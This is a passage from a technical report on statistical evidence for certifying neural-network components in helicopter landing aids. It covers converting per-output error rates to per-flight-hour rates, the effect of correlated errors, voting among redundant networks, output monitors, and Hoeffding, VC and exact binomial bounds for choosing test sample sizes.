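The estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ can't be compared directly with the limit of 10⁻⁴, because the estimate is the probability that the detector fails at one randomly drawn point of an approach, while the limit applies to a whole approach. Since each approach passes through many points, the same estimate is compatible with failures in nearly every approach, if they are all at the far end of the domain, or with no failures in most approaches, if they are all at unusually steep glide angles. A developer therefore needs a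 further step to convert a rate per output into a rate per approach or per flight hour.

### From outputs to flight hours

Dalla Corte sketches this step in his chapter on future developments. He keeps it out of the main proposal because it requires strong assumptions, in particular that errors are independent.

The number of outputs in an hour is N = 3,600 · f, where f is the number of outputs per second. If the Runway Alignment System makes a forecast for each new sample of flight data, f is 5 and N is 18,000. An exceedance rate of 5% then means about 900 exceedances an hour, or one every four seconds.

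The aid, however, works only within 10,000 metres of the runway, a distance the helicopter covers in 2 to 2.7 minutes at 120 to 160 knots. One approach therefore produces about 600 to 800 forecasts, of which 30 to 40 may be exceedances. A helicopter that makes one approach per flight hour produces about 700 forecasts per flight hour, roughly a twenty-fifth of Dalla Corte's N of 18,000. The calculations below keep his N, so their results are per hour of the aid's operation.

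How often the exceedances cause a failure depends on how many it takes to mislead the pilots. Dalla Corte distinguishes three cases and leaves the choice between them to engineering judgement.

**One exceedance is enough.** The probability of at least one in an hour is:

F = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 5%, this probability is almost 1, and so is the probability for a single approach. To meet the major objective of 10⁻⁵, p would have to be about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 90 million times smaller than 5%. The table by severity therefore makes sense only for functions that can tolerate isolated errors. The alignment aid is probably one of them, since a single bad arrow lasts only a fifth of a second.

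**It takes k exceedances in a row.** Here k is the longest tolerable duration of wrong guidance, in seconds, multiplied by f. Dalla Corte's formula is:

F = (N/k) · pᵏ

If wrong guidance becomes dangerous after 1.4 seconds, k is 7. With p = 5%, the formula gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, comfortably below 10⁻⁵.

But the formula misses most of the runs. It divides the hour into N/k separate blocks of seven outputs and counts only the runs that fill a block exactly. A run from the fifth output to the eleventh is just as dangerous, but it lies partly in one block and partly in the next. A run can start at any of the 18,000 outputs, apart from the last few. To count each run only once, one can require the output just before it to be good:

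F ≈ N · (1 − p) · pᵏ

This gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than six times as high and exceeds the objective. With one approach per flight hour, both results would be about 25 times lower and would meet the objective, but the result from Dalla Corte's formula would still be too low by the same factor.

**It takes m exceedances within a time window.** The exceedances no longer have to be consecutive. The window contains n = f · Δ outputs, where Δ is its length in seconds, and the binomial formula gives the probability P that at least m of them are exceedances. Dalla Corte then extends this to an hour:

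F = 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ ≈ N · P

For a window of two seconds, n is 10. With p = 5%, the hourly probability is about 68% if 5 exceedances are enough to mislead the pilots. The probability falls to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ if 8 are needed and to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ if 9 are needed. This formula slightly overstates the risk for independent errors because neighbouring windows overlap, so it counts one cluster of errors several times.

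Comparison with the window formula also confirms the mistake in the run formula. Seven exceedances in a window of seven outputs are the same event as seven in a row, but the window formula gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the run formula gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁶.

The conversion also needs an allowance for the finite test. Dalla Corte adds a separate term for this after the conversion, but does not explain how to calculate it. The term can't be ε itself, since 1 percentage point is a thousand times the major objective. It is simpler to put the upper bound on p into the formula from the start, as Kaindl and Kramer recommend for hazard analyses in general. Even a small margin has a large effect here, since raising p from 4% to 5% makes the result for seven exceedances in a row almost five times as high.

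### When outputs fail together

All these formulas treat successive outputs as statistically independent. In flight, however, successive inputs are nearly identical, so a deterministic network that errs on one image will probably err on the next.

In Pai's example, the 12 images show the same sign in the same light over about 19 metres of taxiway. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in all 12 images or in none. The system then misses the sign as often as the network misses it in a single image, which is 10% of the time. This is 500 times the objective, although the network still meets the required error rate of 0.1 per image.

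Much less correlation is enough to make the system fail the objective. Suppose 2 signs in 1,000 are so faded that the network misses them in every image. They add only about 0.2 percentage points to the miss rate per image, which a developer might not notice. But the system misses at least 0.2% of signs, ten times the objective. Crews based at an airport with such a sign would get no alert for it on any flight.

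Pai accepts that images from one video are not independent, but says he uses the binomial model only to set the requirements. The developer must then verify the component on correlated data, against both the limit per image and the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, and may not use the binomial model for that verification.

I think this reply answers the safety concern but doesn't justify the figure of 10%. A developer who measures how often the system misses whole signs will find the faded ones, whatever model produced the requirement. But Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", and for the limit per image this is true only if the images are independent. If they aren't, a network that meets the 10% limit can still miss far too many signs, while a network that misses every second image, a miss rate of 50%, would never miss a sign because it would always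 get its 6 hits. The 10% is a reasonable target for the people who train the network, but the evidence for safety has to come from the test on whole signs.

A system that just meets the objective misses one sign in 5,000, so the developer needs many thousands of separate encounters in this test to estimate the rate even roughly. A thousand videos of the same sign in the same weather would not count as separate encounters. A company could still collect enough data, at least partly with simulated images.

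### Runs of errors in the alignment aid

The alignment network's errors are even more likely to be correlated. Each input contains the last 60 samples of flight data, 59 of which are also in the next input. A gust or a turn that spoils one forecast will usually spoil the forecasts just before and after it. Dalla Corte lists correlation over time among the network's uncertainties and recommends analysing it, but his conversion formulas do not include it.

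If the exceedances came in runs of 15 that each lasted three seconds, the 900 exceedances in an hour would form 60 runs. Every approach would have two or three runs, all longer than the 1.4 seconds in the example above. The next table compares the results for the same 5% exceedance rate.

| What counts as a failure, and how errors occur | Expected failures per hour of operation at p = 5% | Largest p that meets 10⁻⁵ per hour |
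|---|---|---|
| Any single exceedance | 900 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| At least 7 in a row, independent errors | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8% |
| At least 7 in a row, errors in runs of 15 | 60 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The middle row is close to Dalla Corte's 5%, but only if the errors are independent. If they come in three-second runs, the permitted rate is almost six million times lower. The run length of 15 is an assumption, and real runs may be shorter or longer. But the independent model predicts a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁹ per hour for wrong guidance that lasts five seconds, which is too low to be credible for any equipment.

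A developer can avoid the assumption by counting each time the error stays above τ for 1.4 seconds or longer in the test flights, instead of multiplying p by itself seven times. This measures the rate of these events directly, including the effect of any correlation in the flight data. Pai recommends the same approach for whole signs.

Counting works less well for a major failure. The objective of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour permits one such run in 100,000 hours, and no company will fly a test programme that long for a landing aid. Counting can quickly show that a network is far too bad, for example if a run occurs on the third approach, but it cannot show that the network meets the objective. The remaining reduction has to come from the design of the system around the network.

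### Voting among several networks

One way to get such a reduction is to run several networks in parallel. Dalla Corte assumes that an ensemble of M networks fails on an input if at least half of them exceed the threshold. For three networks this means at least two, and if the networks err independently, the probability is:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 5%, the error rate of the vote is 0.73%, about a seventh of a single network's. If all three networks always err on the same inputs, the error rate remains 5%.

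Real networks lie in between. If a fifth of each network's exceedances occur on inputs that mislead all three, and the rest are independent, the shared exceedances alone make the vote fail on 1% of inputs. The total failure rate is about 1.5%, twice what the independent model predicts. Adding more networks would reduce the independent part, but the total would never fall below 1%.

The common part of the error is probably large in the alignment aid. Wind isn't among the network's inputs, so a sudden gust would cause errors in every network that gets the same flight data. Networks trained on the same flights also share the gaps in that data. Dalla Corte warns that his estimate may be optimistic if the models are highly correlated, and he requires applicants to verify their independence, which they can do with the test results. If p is 5% for each of two independent networks, both should exceed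 τ on 0.25% of inputs. A much larger share in the test would show that their errors are correlated.

The formula suits a system that uses the middle of the three forecasts, but not one that averages them. If the three errors are 10, 10 and 1,200 metres, the middle forecast is 10 metres off. The average could be off by about 407 metres, which exceeds the 370-metre threshold even though only one network failed.

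Two networks cannot form a majority when they disagree. By Dalla Corte's rule, a pair fails if either network exceeds the threshold, and with p = 5% this happens on 9.75% of inputs, almost twice as often as with one network. A pair is more useful if the system compares the two outputs and shows guidance only when they roughly agree. It then misleads the pilots only when both networks are wrong in a similar way. For independent networks this happens on at most 0.25% of inputs, but the guidance disappears on up to about 10% of inputs. This is a good trade for the alignment aid, since a missing arrow is a minor failure and a wrong one is major. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, 2023) uses two redundant networks to reach assurance level C, and makes them dissimilar to try to limit the errors they share.

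Voting across networks also does not remove the correlation between errors over time. If a gust misleads two of the three networks for three seconds, the vote fails for three seconds. The 0.73% is still a rate per output, so converting it with the formula for independent errors repeats the mistake described above.

### Monitoring the output

A monitor checks each output and withholds those that look wrong. Dalla Corte mentions that one could account for its effect but gives no formula. The basic arithmetic is simple. If the monitor catches a share c of the exceedances, the rate that remains is:

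p(remaining) = p · (1 − c)

With p = 5% and c = 90%, 0.5% of all outputs are still misleading. In an hour, the monitor catches 810 of the 900 exceedances and lets 90 through. It will also block some correct outputs. If it blocks 2% of them, the pilots lose another 342 outputs, and the display is blank for about 6% of the time.

A developer has to measure c, the share of exceedances that the monitor catches in operation, as carefully as p, and on errors that the network actually makes. If the developer tunes the monitor on the same errors later used to test it, the measured value of c will be too high.

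How much the monitor helps against long runs again depends on correlation. If it detects each exceedance independently with a probability of 90%, a run of seven undetected exceedances becomes ten million times less likely. But if a run has a single cause, the monitor will probably either detect the whole run or miss it entirely. In the example with 60 runs an hour, 6 an hour would then go undetected, only a tenfold reduction.

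The choice of checks therefore matters more than the monitor's average catch rate. The health monitor that Durand and colleagues describe checks whether the network's confidence is high enough, whether the runway is the expected one, whether its corners form a plausible shape and whether the estimated position has made a large jump. In the alignment aid, a check for jumps would catch many isolated exceedances, which the pilots would probably have ignored, but it would miss a forecast that drifts slowly to one side and stays there. A comparison with an independent source, such as the flight management system, is more likely to catch such drift.

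To reduce 60 runs an hour to 10⁻⁵ an hour, the safeguards around the network could let through only one run in six million. With a single approach per flight hour, they could still let through at most one in 200,000. A pilot's cross-check helps, but the hazard assessment already accounts for the crew when it classes wrong guidance as major rather than something worse.

Dalla Corte suggests instead that the hardware objectives may be inadequate for AI and that new ones may be necessary. This is hard to accept for the objectives themselves, because an arrow that points the wrong way for three seconds has the same effect on the pilots whether a faulty circuit or a neural network produced it.

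## From a test result to a guaranteed bound

The permitted rates limit the failure probability p, which nobody can observe. A test measures only the exceedance rate ExR, which depends partly on chance. A network with p = 5% has five exceedances on average in 100 independent outputs, but about one test in 27 would show at most one. A developer therefore has to work out how far p could lie above the measured rate. Dalla Corte suggests calculating this distance, the slack ε, with Hoeffding's inequality (1963).

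### Hoeffding's inequality

Write Xᵢ = 1 if output i in the test is an exceedance and Xᵢ = 0 if it is not. The average of these ones and zeros is ExR. The inequality requires that every Xᵢ has the same probability p of being 1 and that the results are independent, so that one result gives no information about another. Then, for n results and any positive ε:

Pr(|ExR − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x. This is the two-sided version, which covers measured rates that are too high as well as too low. For safety only the second error matters, and the one-sided version covers it alone:

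Pr(p − ExR ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 results and a slack of 5 percentage points, 2nε² is 5. The probability that the test understates p by 5 points or more is at most exp(−5), or 0.7%. With 2,000 results, the exponent doubles and the bound falls to 0.005%.

### Where the exponent comes from

The proof of the one-sided version first rewrites the bad event, that ExR lies below p by at least ε, as a condition on a sum. Let Yᵢ = p − Xᵢ, which equals p for an acceptable output and p − 1 for an exceedance, and has mean zero. The bad event occurs exactly when Y₁ + … + Yₙ is at least nε.

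The next step is to multiply both sides by a positive number s and take exponentials, which preserves the order. The bad event is now that exp(s · ΣYᵢ) reaches exp(snε). Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can reach a high level: the probability is at most the mean divided by the level. If the average wage in a town is €2,000, at most a fifth of the workers can earn €10,000 or more. Applied here, with E standing for the mean, it gives:

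Pr(p − ExR ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) · E[exp(s · ΣYᵢ)]

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The last factor is therefore E[exp(sY)] raised to the power n. This step requires independence, and it is why the probability shrinks exponentially as the test grows.

The remaining step is to limit E[exp(sY)]. Hoeffding's lemma limits it to at most exp(s²/8), because Y has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1. For small s, the logarithm of E[exp(sY)] is about s²/2 times the variance of Y. The variance of any quantity confined to an interval of length 1 is at most 1/4, so the logarithm is at most about s²/8. For ones and zeros, the variance is p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 when p is one half. The full proof shows that the same limit holds for large s.

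Putting the pieces together:

Pr(p − ExR ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε + ns²/8)

This holds for every positive s, and the right-hand side is smallest when s = 4ε, which makes the exponent −4nε² + 2nε² = −2nε². The same argument with Xᵢ − p in place of p − Xᵢ covers measured rates that are too high. Adding the two probabilities gives the factor of 2 in the two-sided version.

Each output contributes only a 1 or a 0 to this argument, so it makes no difference whether the network errs in gusts, in fast descents or on a random scatter of inputs. The argument doesn't depend on p either, since the lemma assumes the largest possible variance. As Pai notes, this generality makes the result pessimistic. At p = 3.4%, for example, the variance is about 0.033, roughly an eighth of the 0.25 the lemma assumes, and tighter bounds exploit the difference.

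The inequality bounds the failure probability p only under the test conditions, so if every test day was calm, the bound applies only to calm days.

### The acceptance rule

In Dalla Corte's process, safety engineers set the significance level δ, and the team responsible for the learning process calculates ε. He fixes δ at 0.0001 and accepts any method that achieves it. For the Runway Alignment System he names Hoeffding's two-sided inequality as an adequate choice, but he leaves ε as a symbol in the final requirement. To get a number, one sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for ε:

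2 · exp(−2nε²) = δ

2nε² = ln(2/δ)

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The acceptance rule then subtracts this slack from the permitted rate:

ExR ≤ permitted rate − ε

Under this rule, a network whose p is above the permitted rate passes with a probability of at most δ, however its errors are spread over the inputs. To pass, its ExR must be at least ε below the permitted rate, and therefore more than ε below p. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most δ. If p is within the limit, the network may pass or fail, but a pass is then correct.

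With probability 1 − δ, the test set is one for which p < ExR + ε. If a network passes on such a test set, ExR + ε is at most the permitted rate, so p is below that rate.

The two-sided formula is slightly stricter than necessary. Only a measured error rate that is too low can lead to a wrong acceptance, so the probability of a wrong acceptance is at most δ/2. A developer who wants a limit of exactly δ can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses this one-sided form to certify rules about the behaviour of neural networks in computer systems. With 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the slack is about 0.55 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 97% guarantees a true accuracy of at least 96.45%.

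### An example with 7,284 samples

Dalla Corte illustrates another part of his method with a table of 7,284 validation samples for a network that takes images as input. He lists an exceedance rate for each of six combinations of light and visibility, and together they amount to about 58 exceedances, or 0.80%. He calculates no overall bound from them. Suppose that the same numbers came from 7,284 independent test samples. With δ = 0.0001, the slack is:

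ε = √(ln(20,000) / 14,568) = √(9.90 / 14,568) = 0.0261

The slack is 2.61 percentage points, so p is at most 0.80% + 2.61%, or about 3.4%. The next table shows how it affects each of Dalla Corte's limits.

| Severity of a misleading output | Permitted rate | Ceiling for ExR | Most exceedances allowed in 7,284 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% | 7.39% | 538 |
| Major | 5% | 2.39% | 174 |
| Hazardous | 3% | 0.39% | 28 |
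| Catastrophic | 1% | Below zero | No result passes |

With 58 exceedances, the network easily passes the limit for a major failure. It fails the hazardous limit, although its measured rate is less than a third of the permitted 3%. No network could pass the 1% limit in this test, because even with no exceedances the upper bound on p would be ε, which is 2.61%. The developer would need more samples or a tighter bound.

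Most of the 3.4% is slack, and much of that slack comes from the worst-case variance used in the proof. If p were 3.4%, the test would have produced about 248 exceedances on average, and the chance of seeing 58 or fewer would be far below one in 10,000. The bound is valid, but it is a poor estimate of the network's actual failure probability, which is probably close to 0.8%.

The one-sided formula changes little here, lowering ε to 2.51 points and raising the ceiling for a major failure from 174 exceedances to 181.

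The 7,284 samples must be independent. The alignment network would produce that many forecasts in about 24 minutes of flight, but neighbouring forecasts share most of their input, so they would amount to far fewer than 7,284 independent samples.

### What δ means

The significance level describes the test procedure. If a laboratory repeated the test many times on the same network, each time with 7,284 new inputs, p would stay the same but ExR would vary. In the long run, at most one test in 10,000 would give an ExR that differs from p by 2.61 points or more.

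The probability that a network that has passed is over the limit depends on which networks are submitted, and it can be much higher than 0.01%. Suppose companies A and B take the same test with the same δ. Company A submits only networks with p = 5.1%, just above the major limit. At most one in 10,000 of them passes, but every one that passes is over the limit. Company B submits only networks with p = 1%, so none of its accepted networks is over the limit.

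To calculate that probability for a particular network, we need to know or assume how common each value of p was among the candidates before the test. Bayesian methods, which Pai lists among his ideas for future work, combine such an assumption, called a prior, with the test result. An authority that relies on δ alone doesn't have to agree on a prior, but its guarantee is about how rarely the test accepts bad networks, not about the particular network being tested.

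A δ of 0.0001 also doesn't measure how many outputs or flights go wrong. It can't be compared with the major safety objective of 10⁻⁵, which is a rate per flight hour and so has different units. If a test result is misleading by chance, every helicopter with that network has the excess failure probability on every approach until somebody notices, and more flying doesn't reduce it.

If the test results are independent, the test is very unlikely to understate p by much more than the slack. In the example, the probability that it understates p by 2.61 points or more is at most 0.00005. For twice that distance, 5.2 points, the exponent −2nε² is four times as large, so the probability is at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

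A failed test also does not show that a network is unsafe. With 219 exceedances in 7,284 samples, ExR is 3.0% and the network fails the major limit, but p could be between 0.4% and 5.6%. Under the rule, the developer must show that the network meets the limit, and can respond to a failed test with a larger test or a better network.

Sources use different letters and names, which makes these misunderstandings more likely. Some authors call ε the "accuracy" and δ the "confidence", although a smaller δ means more confidence. Pai avoids both words because they already have other meanings in aircraft certification, and calls ε the tolerance. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) swaps the two letters when it discusses training data, so that δ is the slack and ε the probability of being wrong.

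### Why the network must be fixed first

The formula holds only for a network that the developer fixed before seeing the data. For example, a program could store every training example for the alignment aid, return the recorded movement when an input exactly matches a stored one, and otherwise predict no movement. On 7,284 training examples with distinct inputs it makes no errors, so ExR is zero and the formula would limit p to 2.61%. But each input consists of 600 numbers, and the same combination will hardly ever recur in flight, so the program would predict no movement on nearly every approach. At the design speeds this prediction is wrong by more than 600 metres, so p is close to 100%.

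The proof fails on the training examples because learning adjusts the weights until the errors on those examples are small. Each Xᵢ then depends on all the examples through the weights, so the results are no longer independent, and their mean is usually lower than p. The weights cannot have been fitted to a separate test set, so every input in it has the same probability p of producing an exceedance.

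Data can also help to choose among networks without breaking the guarantee, provided that the slack grows to allow for the choice. Jiang (2020) explains the correction in slides for a machine learning textbook. Suppose there are M candidate networks, all fixed in advance. The union bound says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that the measured rate is off by more than ε for any of the M networks is therefore at most:

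2M · exp(−2nε²)

The slack becomes √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)). The bound then holds for all M candidates at once, including the one that the developer picks for its good score. For a handful of candidates the correction is small, because M appears inside a logarithm. With 100 networks, the slack in the example rises from 2.61 to 3.16 points.

But training chooses among far more than 100 networks. If a computer stores each of the alignment network's roughly 43,000 weights in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 1,376,000 possible combinations of weights, and training could in principle arrive at any of them. With this M and 7,284 samples, the formula gives a slack of more than 800 percentage points, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. To get the slack back to 2.61 points, the developer would need about 700 million independent training examples.

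Pai limits the gap between a network's true and measured error with the expression 2 · exp(−2nε²), and says that developers can use it to derive the sizes of both the training and the test set. He cites the union bound alongside Hoeffding's inequality, but his formula omits the factor M for the number of networks. This is correct for a test set, since only one network is left by then and M is 1, but not for training data, where the number of networks makes the problem hard. Pai's requirement that the sign detector miss at most 10% of images in the test doesn't depend on the training-data claim.

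The work by Jin and colleagues has the same gap. Their software divides the range of possible inputs into boxes and derives a rule for each box from the data, such as "in this box the output should lie between these values". It then applies Hoeffding's inequality to the rules using the same data, but their proof treats each rule as if it had been fixed independently of the data.

Their experiments are weak evidence that this does no harm, because the check they used is very easy to pass. They tested the rules on separate data for four applications, and all the rules from their main method met the certified accuracy. But they count a rule's errors as a share of the whole data set, including the samples outside its box. A rule whose box contains 1% of the samples therefore can't score below 99%, even if it is wrong about every sample inside. In one of the four applications, aiming 5G radio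 beams, the rules were right for only 43% of the samples they covered, yet all of them passed.

### The price of using training data

The union bound requires a finite number of possible networks, but in most theory the weights are real numbers, so the number is infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a replacement for the count, now known as the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane, for example, have a VC dimension of 3 because they can separate three points in all eight ways if the points form a triangle, but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen ways.

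The theorem covers models that are either right or wrong on each input, and the threshold τ puts a regression model in this form. In this report's letters, the version that Delseny and colleagues give says that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

p ≤ ExR(training) + ε, where ε ≤ C₁ · √(VC/n) + C₂ · √(ln(1/δ)/n)

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and n is now the number of training examples. The second term is much like Hoeffding's slack. The first term accounts for using the training data to choose the network, and it is small only when there are many more examples than the VC dimension.

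The VC dimension is hard to determine for most models. Delseny and colleagues give one small network, with ten inputs and two layers of twelve neurons, a VC dimension of 301, the number of its weights. For a deep network they assume 100,000 and ask how many examples would bring the slack down to 10⁻⁵. With C₁ = 1, the first term gives:

√(10⁵/n) = 10⁻⁵, so n = 10⁵ / 10⁻¹⁰ = 10¹⁵

Recording 10¹⁵ samples at five per second would take more than six million years. Delseny and colleagues call the approach theoretically correct but practically intractable, and conclude that there is currently no way to link error rates on a data set to those in reality.

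That conclusion is too broad, because it mixes the difficulty of using training data with that of achieving a slack as small as 10⁻⁵, which would take a huge number of samples with any data. By Hoeffding's inequality, an independent test set would need about 50 billion samples for the same slack at δ = 0.0001. That is 20,000 times fewer than with training data, but still more than any company will collect. At the example's slack of 2.61 percentage points, the VC bound requires roughly 63 million training examples for the alignment network, if the VC dimension equals the network's 43,000 weights and C₁ is 1. An independent test set needs 7,284. For a limit of a few per cent, a separate test set therefore links the measured error rate to the real one, as long as it represents operation.

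Kaindl and Kramer still hope to get a useful bound from training data. As the upper bound in their hazard analysis, they propose the training error plus a term for the model's complexity. They acknowledge that bounds based on the VC dimension do not work for deep networks, which often perform well on new data even though they could in theory memorise their training data. They see more promise in newer bounds, including one based on how far a trained network can be compressed. When they wrote in 2020, that bound was still orders of magnitude larger than the measured error, but it ranked networks in roughly the right order. A developer could use such a bound to choose between candidates and then measure ExR for the chosen network on a test set.

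EASA's guidance accepts both kinds of bound. Dalla Corte defines the generalisation gap too loosely, letting the measured error come from training, validation or test data. His global requirement avoids this problem because it applies to the test set. The simple formula would not be valid for validation data, because the final network depends on them as well as on the training data.

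## Choosing the confidence level and the sample size

Hoeffding's inequality gives the slack ε for a test of known size. Before the test, a developer has the opposite problem, which is how many independent samples to collect for a slack the project can live with. Solving the same formula for n gives:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The table shows the result for four significance levels and three values of the slack, in percentage points.

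| δ | Confidence level | ε = 2 points | ε = 1 point | ε = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 4,612 | 18,445 | 73,778 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 6,623 | 26,492 | 105,967 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 9,502 | 38,005 | 152,019 |
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 12,380 | 49,518 | 198,070 |

Halving ε takes four times the data because ε is squared in the formula. Raising the confidence level takes much less additional data because δ is inside a logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.99% confidence makes the accepted risk of a false bound 500 times smaller but takes only about 2.7 times the data. A developer who is short of samples therefore gains little by arguing for a lower confidence level.

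Dalla Corte remarks that fixing δ indirectly sets a requirement on the size of the data sets. The requirement is loose because he leaves ε to the developer. Under a 5% limit, the two-sided formula requires at least 1,981 test samples, and a network tested on that many passes only if it has no exceedances. With a larger test, the developer decides how much of the 5% to give up as slack.

### Where the values of δ come from

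Dalla Corte takes his δ of 0.0001 from Claudia Ranieri's *Safety process for aeronautical AI-based systems certification* (2023), an earlier Politecnico di Milano thesis also written with Leonardo's helicopter division. Ranieri, who later co-advised Dalla Corte, developed a safety process for the Visual Landing System, the runway detector that switches on the alignment aid. Dalla Corte gives no safety argument for the value and applies it to every severity class. The university's archive does not make Ranieri's text public, so other engineers cannot look up her reasons there.

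Pai sets δ to 0.001, arguing briefly that it should be proportional to the order of magnitude of the safety objective. The value matches the braking alert's objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. But δ is not a failure rate in flight, and nothing in the safety assessment makes it proportional to one. It is also unclear which objective should apply, since the learned component has its own objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

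A better argument would start from the number of networks that an authority expects to test. Suppose it tests 200 and, in the worst case, all of them are slightly over the limit. With a δ of 0.05, up to ten could pass on average. With 0.001 the average is at most 0.2, and with 0.0001 it is at most 0.02, so the chance that any bad network passes is at most 2%. This is a reason to reject the 95% level common in other fields. It doesn't settle the choice between Pai's value and Ranieri's, but the stricter one needs only 30% more data, so the disagreement hardly matters in practice.

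Pai's choice of ε matters more. He sets ε to 0.012, half of the 2.4-percentage-point gap between the tolerable miss rate and the test requirement, and leaves the other half as extra margin. The formula then gives 26,393 samples, about four times the 6,599 it would give if he used the whole gap.

If each encounter with a sign supplies one independent image, Pai's test takes about 13,200 flights, at two signs per flight.

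### The developer's risk

The acceptance rule limits the chance that a bad network passes, but neither the rule nor the sample-size formula accounts for the chance that a good network fails.

With a 5% limit and 49,518 samples, the slack is 1 percentage point, so the network passes if its measured exceedance rate is at most 4%. A developer who planned with the formula alone could therefore run a large test on a network whose true rate is exactly 4%, which would fail about half the time.

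A larger sample raises the ceiling and makes the measured rate less variable, so the same network is more likely to pass. With 60,000 samples the ceiling is 4.09%, and the network passes about 87% of the time. With 100,000 samples the ceiling is 4.30%, and the network fails about once in a million tests.

The developer can also plan for two attempts, each with fresh data and a significance level of δ/2. The chance that a bad network passes either attempt is then still at most δ, and each attempt needs only 7% more samples for the same slack. A developer who instead keeps repeating a failed test at the full δ will eventually pass by chance.

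The other way to lower the risk is to use a better network. A network with a true error rate of 4% needs about 61,000 samples to have a 90% chance of passing under a 5% limit, while one with a true error rate of 2% needs about 6,400.

### Counting exactly

All these numbers are larger than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variance. Each result in a test of exceedances is either one or zero, and the number of exceedances follows a binomial distribution. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson used this distribution in 1934 to construct exact confidence limits.

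Let P be the permitted rate and k the number of exceedances that the test allows. The developer takes the largest k for which a network exactly at the limit would almost never do so well:

Σ C(n, i) · Pⁱ · (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, for i = 0 to k

The sum is the probability that a network with rate P has k or fewer exceedances in n independent samples. A network with a higher rate is even less likely to have so few, so the rule covers every network over the limit. No separate slack is needed, because the gap between k/n and P already allows for chance.

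The table applies this to the earlier example of 7,284 samples, with a δ of 0.0001.

| Permitted rate | Most exceedances, two-sided Hoeffding | Most exceedances, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 538 | 634 |
| 5% | 174 | 296 |
| 3% | 28 | 165 |
| 1% | No result passes | 42 |

Little of the difference comes from the exact rule being one-sided, since a one-sided Hoeffding bound still allows only 181 exceedances under the 5% limit. The gain is largest at low rates, where the true variance is furthest below the worst case.

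The upper bound on p from a finished test is the value of p at which the probability of the observed count or a lower one is exactly δ. With 58 exceedances in 7,284 samples, the bound is about 1.26%, compared with 3.4% from Hoeffding's inequality. The network in that example would now meet the 3% limit that it failed before, with no change to the network or the data.

The exact method also reduces the number of samples a developer has to plan for. The next table gives approximate sample sizes for a 90% chance of passing a 5% limit.

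| True rate of the network | Two-sided Hoeffding | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 61,000 | 11,000 |
| 3% | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| 2% | 6,400 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 450 |

If each approach supplies one independent forecast, testing an alignment-aid network with a true rate of 1% takes about 450 approaches with the exact method, instead of 3,500 with Hoeffding's bound. This difference could determine whether the test is affordable. Dalla Corte's proposal already permits the exact method. For a simple count of exceedances in independent samples, the only advantage of Hoeffding's bound seems to be that it can be calculated by hand.

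Pai suggests replacing the binomial distribution with a normal one to reduce the sample size. He adds that the normal distribution's assumptions have to hold, and for rare errors they don't hold very well. In the example with 58 exceedances, the usual normal formula gives an upper bound of 1.18%, which is lower than the exact 1.26% and therefore not quite safe. With no exceedances, it gives an upper bound of zero whatever the sample size. The approximation also saves no useful computing time, since a computer can calculate the exact limit in a moment.

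### Bounds that use the variance

The exact method works only when each independent result is a one or a zero, which makes it awkward to use for the alignment aid. The aid makes about 700 forecasts per approach, and most of them are closely related. Picking one forecast from each approach gives independent results but discards the rest.

A developer can instead record the share of forecasts that were exceedances in each approach. These shares lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the binomial distribution no longer applies. If every approach produces the same number of forecasts, their average still estimates p. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case, but again assumes the largest possible variance. Bernstein bounds, named after the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, use the actual variance. Since nobody knows that in advance, Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published a version in 2009 that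 uses the variance V measured in the test:

ε = √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The square-root term is small when the results vary little. The last term is needed because the variance is estimated from the same data, and it shrinks quickly as the number of test samples grows.

Suppose a company flies 2,000 approaches. In 80 of them, a quarter of the forecasts are exceedances, and the rest have none, so the average share is 1%. The variance is only 0.0024. With a δ of 0.0001, the Bernstein slack is 1.64 points, which gives an upper bound on p of 2.64%. The two-sided Hoeffding slack is 4.98 points, which gives an upper bound of 5.98%, above the 5% limit.

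For data that are only ones and zeros, the exact method is still better. With the 58 exceedances in 7,284 samples, it gives an upper bound of 1.26%, compared with 1.58% from the Bernstein formula and 3.4% from Hoeffding's.

### Where testing stops being feasible

The best possible result of a test is no exceedance at all. A network with failure probability p achieves this in n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that p is at most P, the test must be long enough that (1 − P)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives:

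n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − P) ≈ ln(1/δ) / P

For a 5% limit and a δ of 0.0001, 180 samples are enough. The two-sided Hoeffding formula asks for 1,981.

| Limit to demonstrate | Samples without exceedance, δ = 0.05 | Samples without exceedance, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 180 |
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
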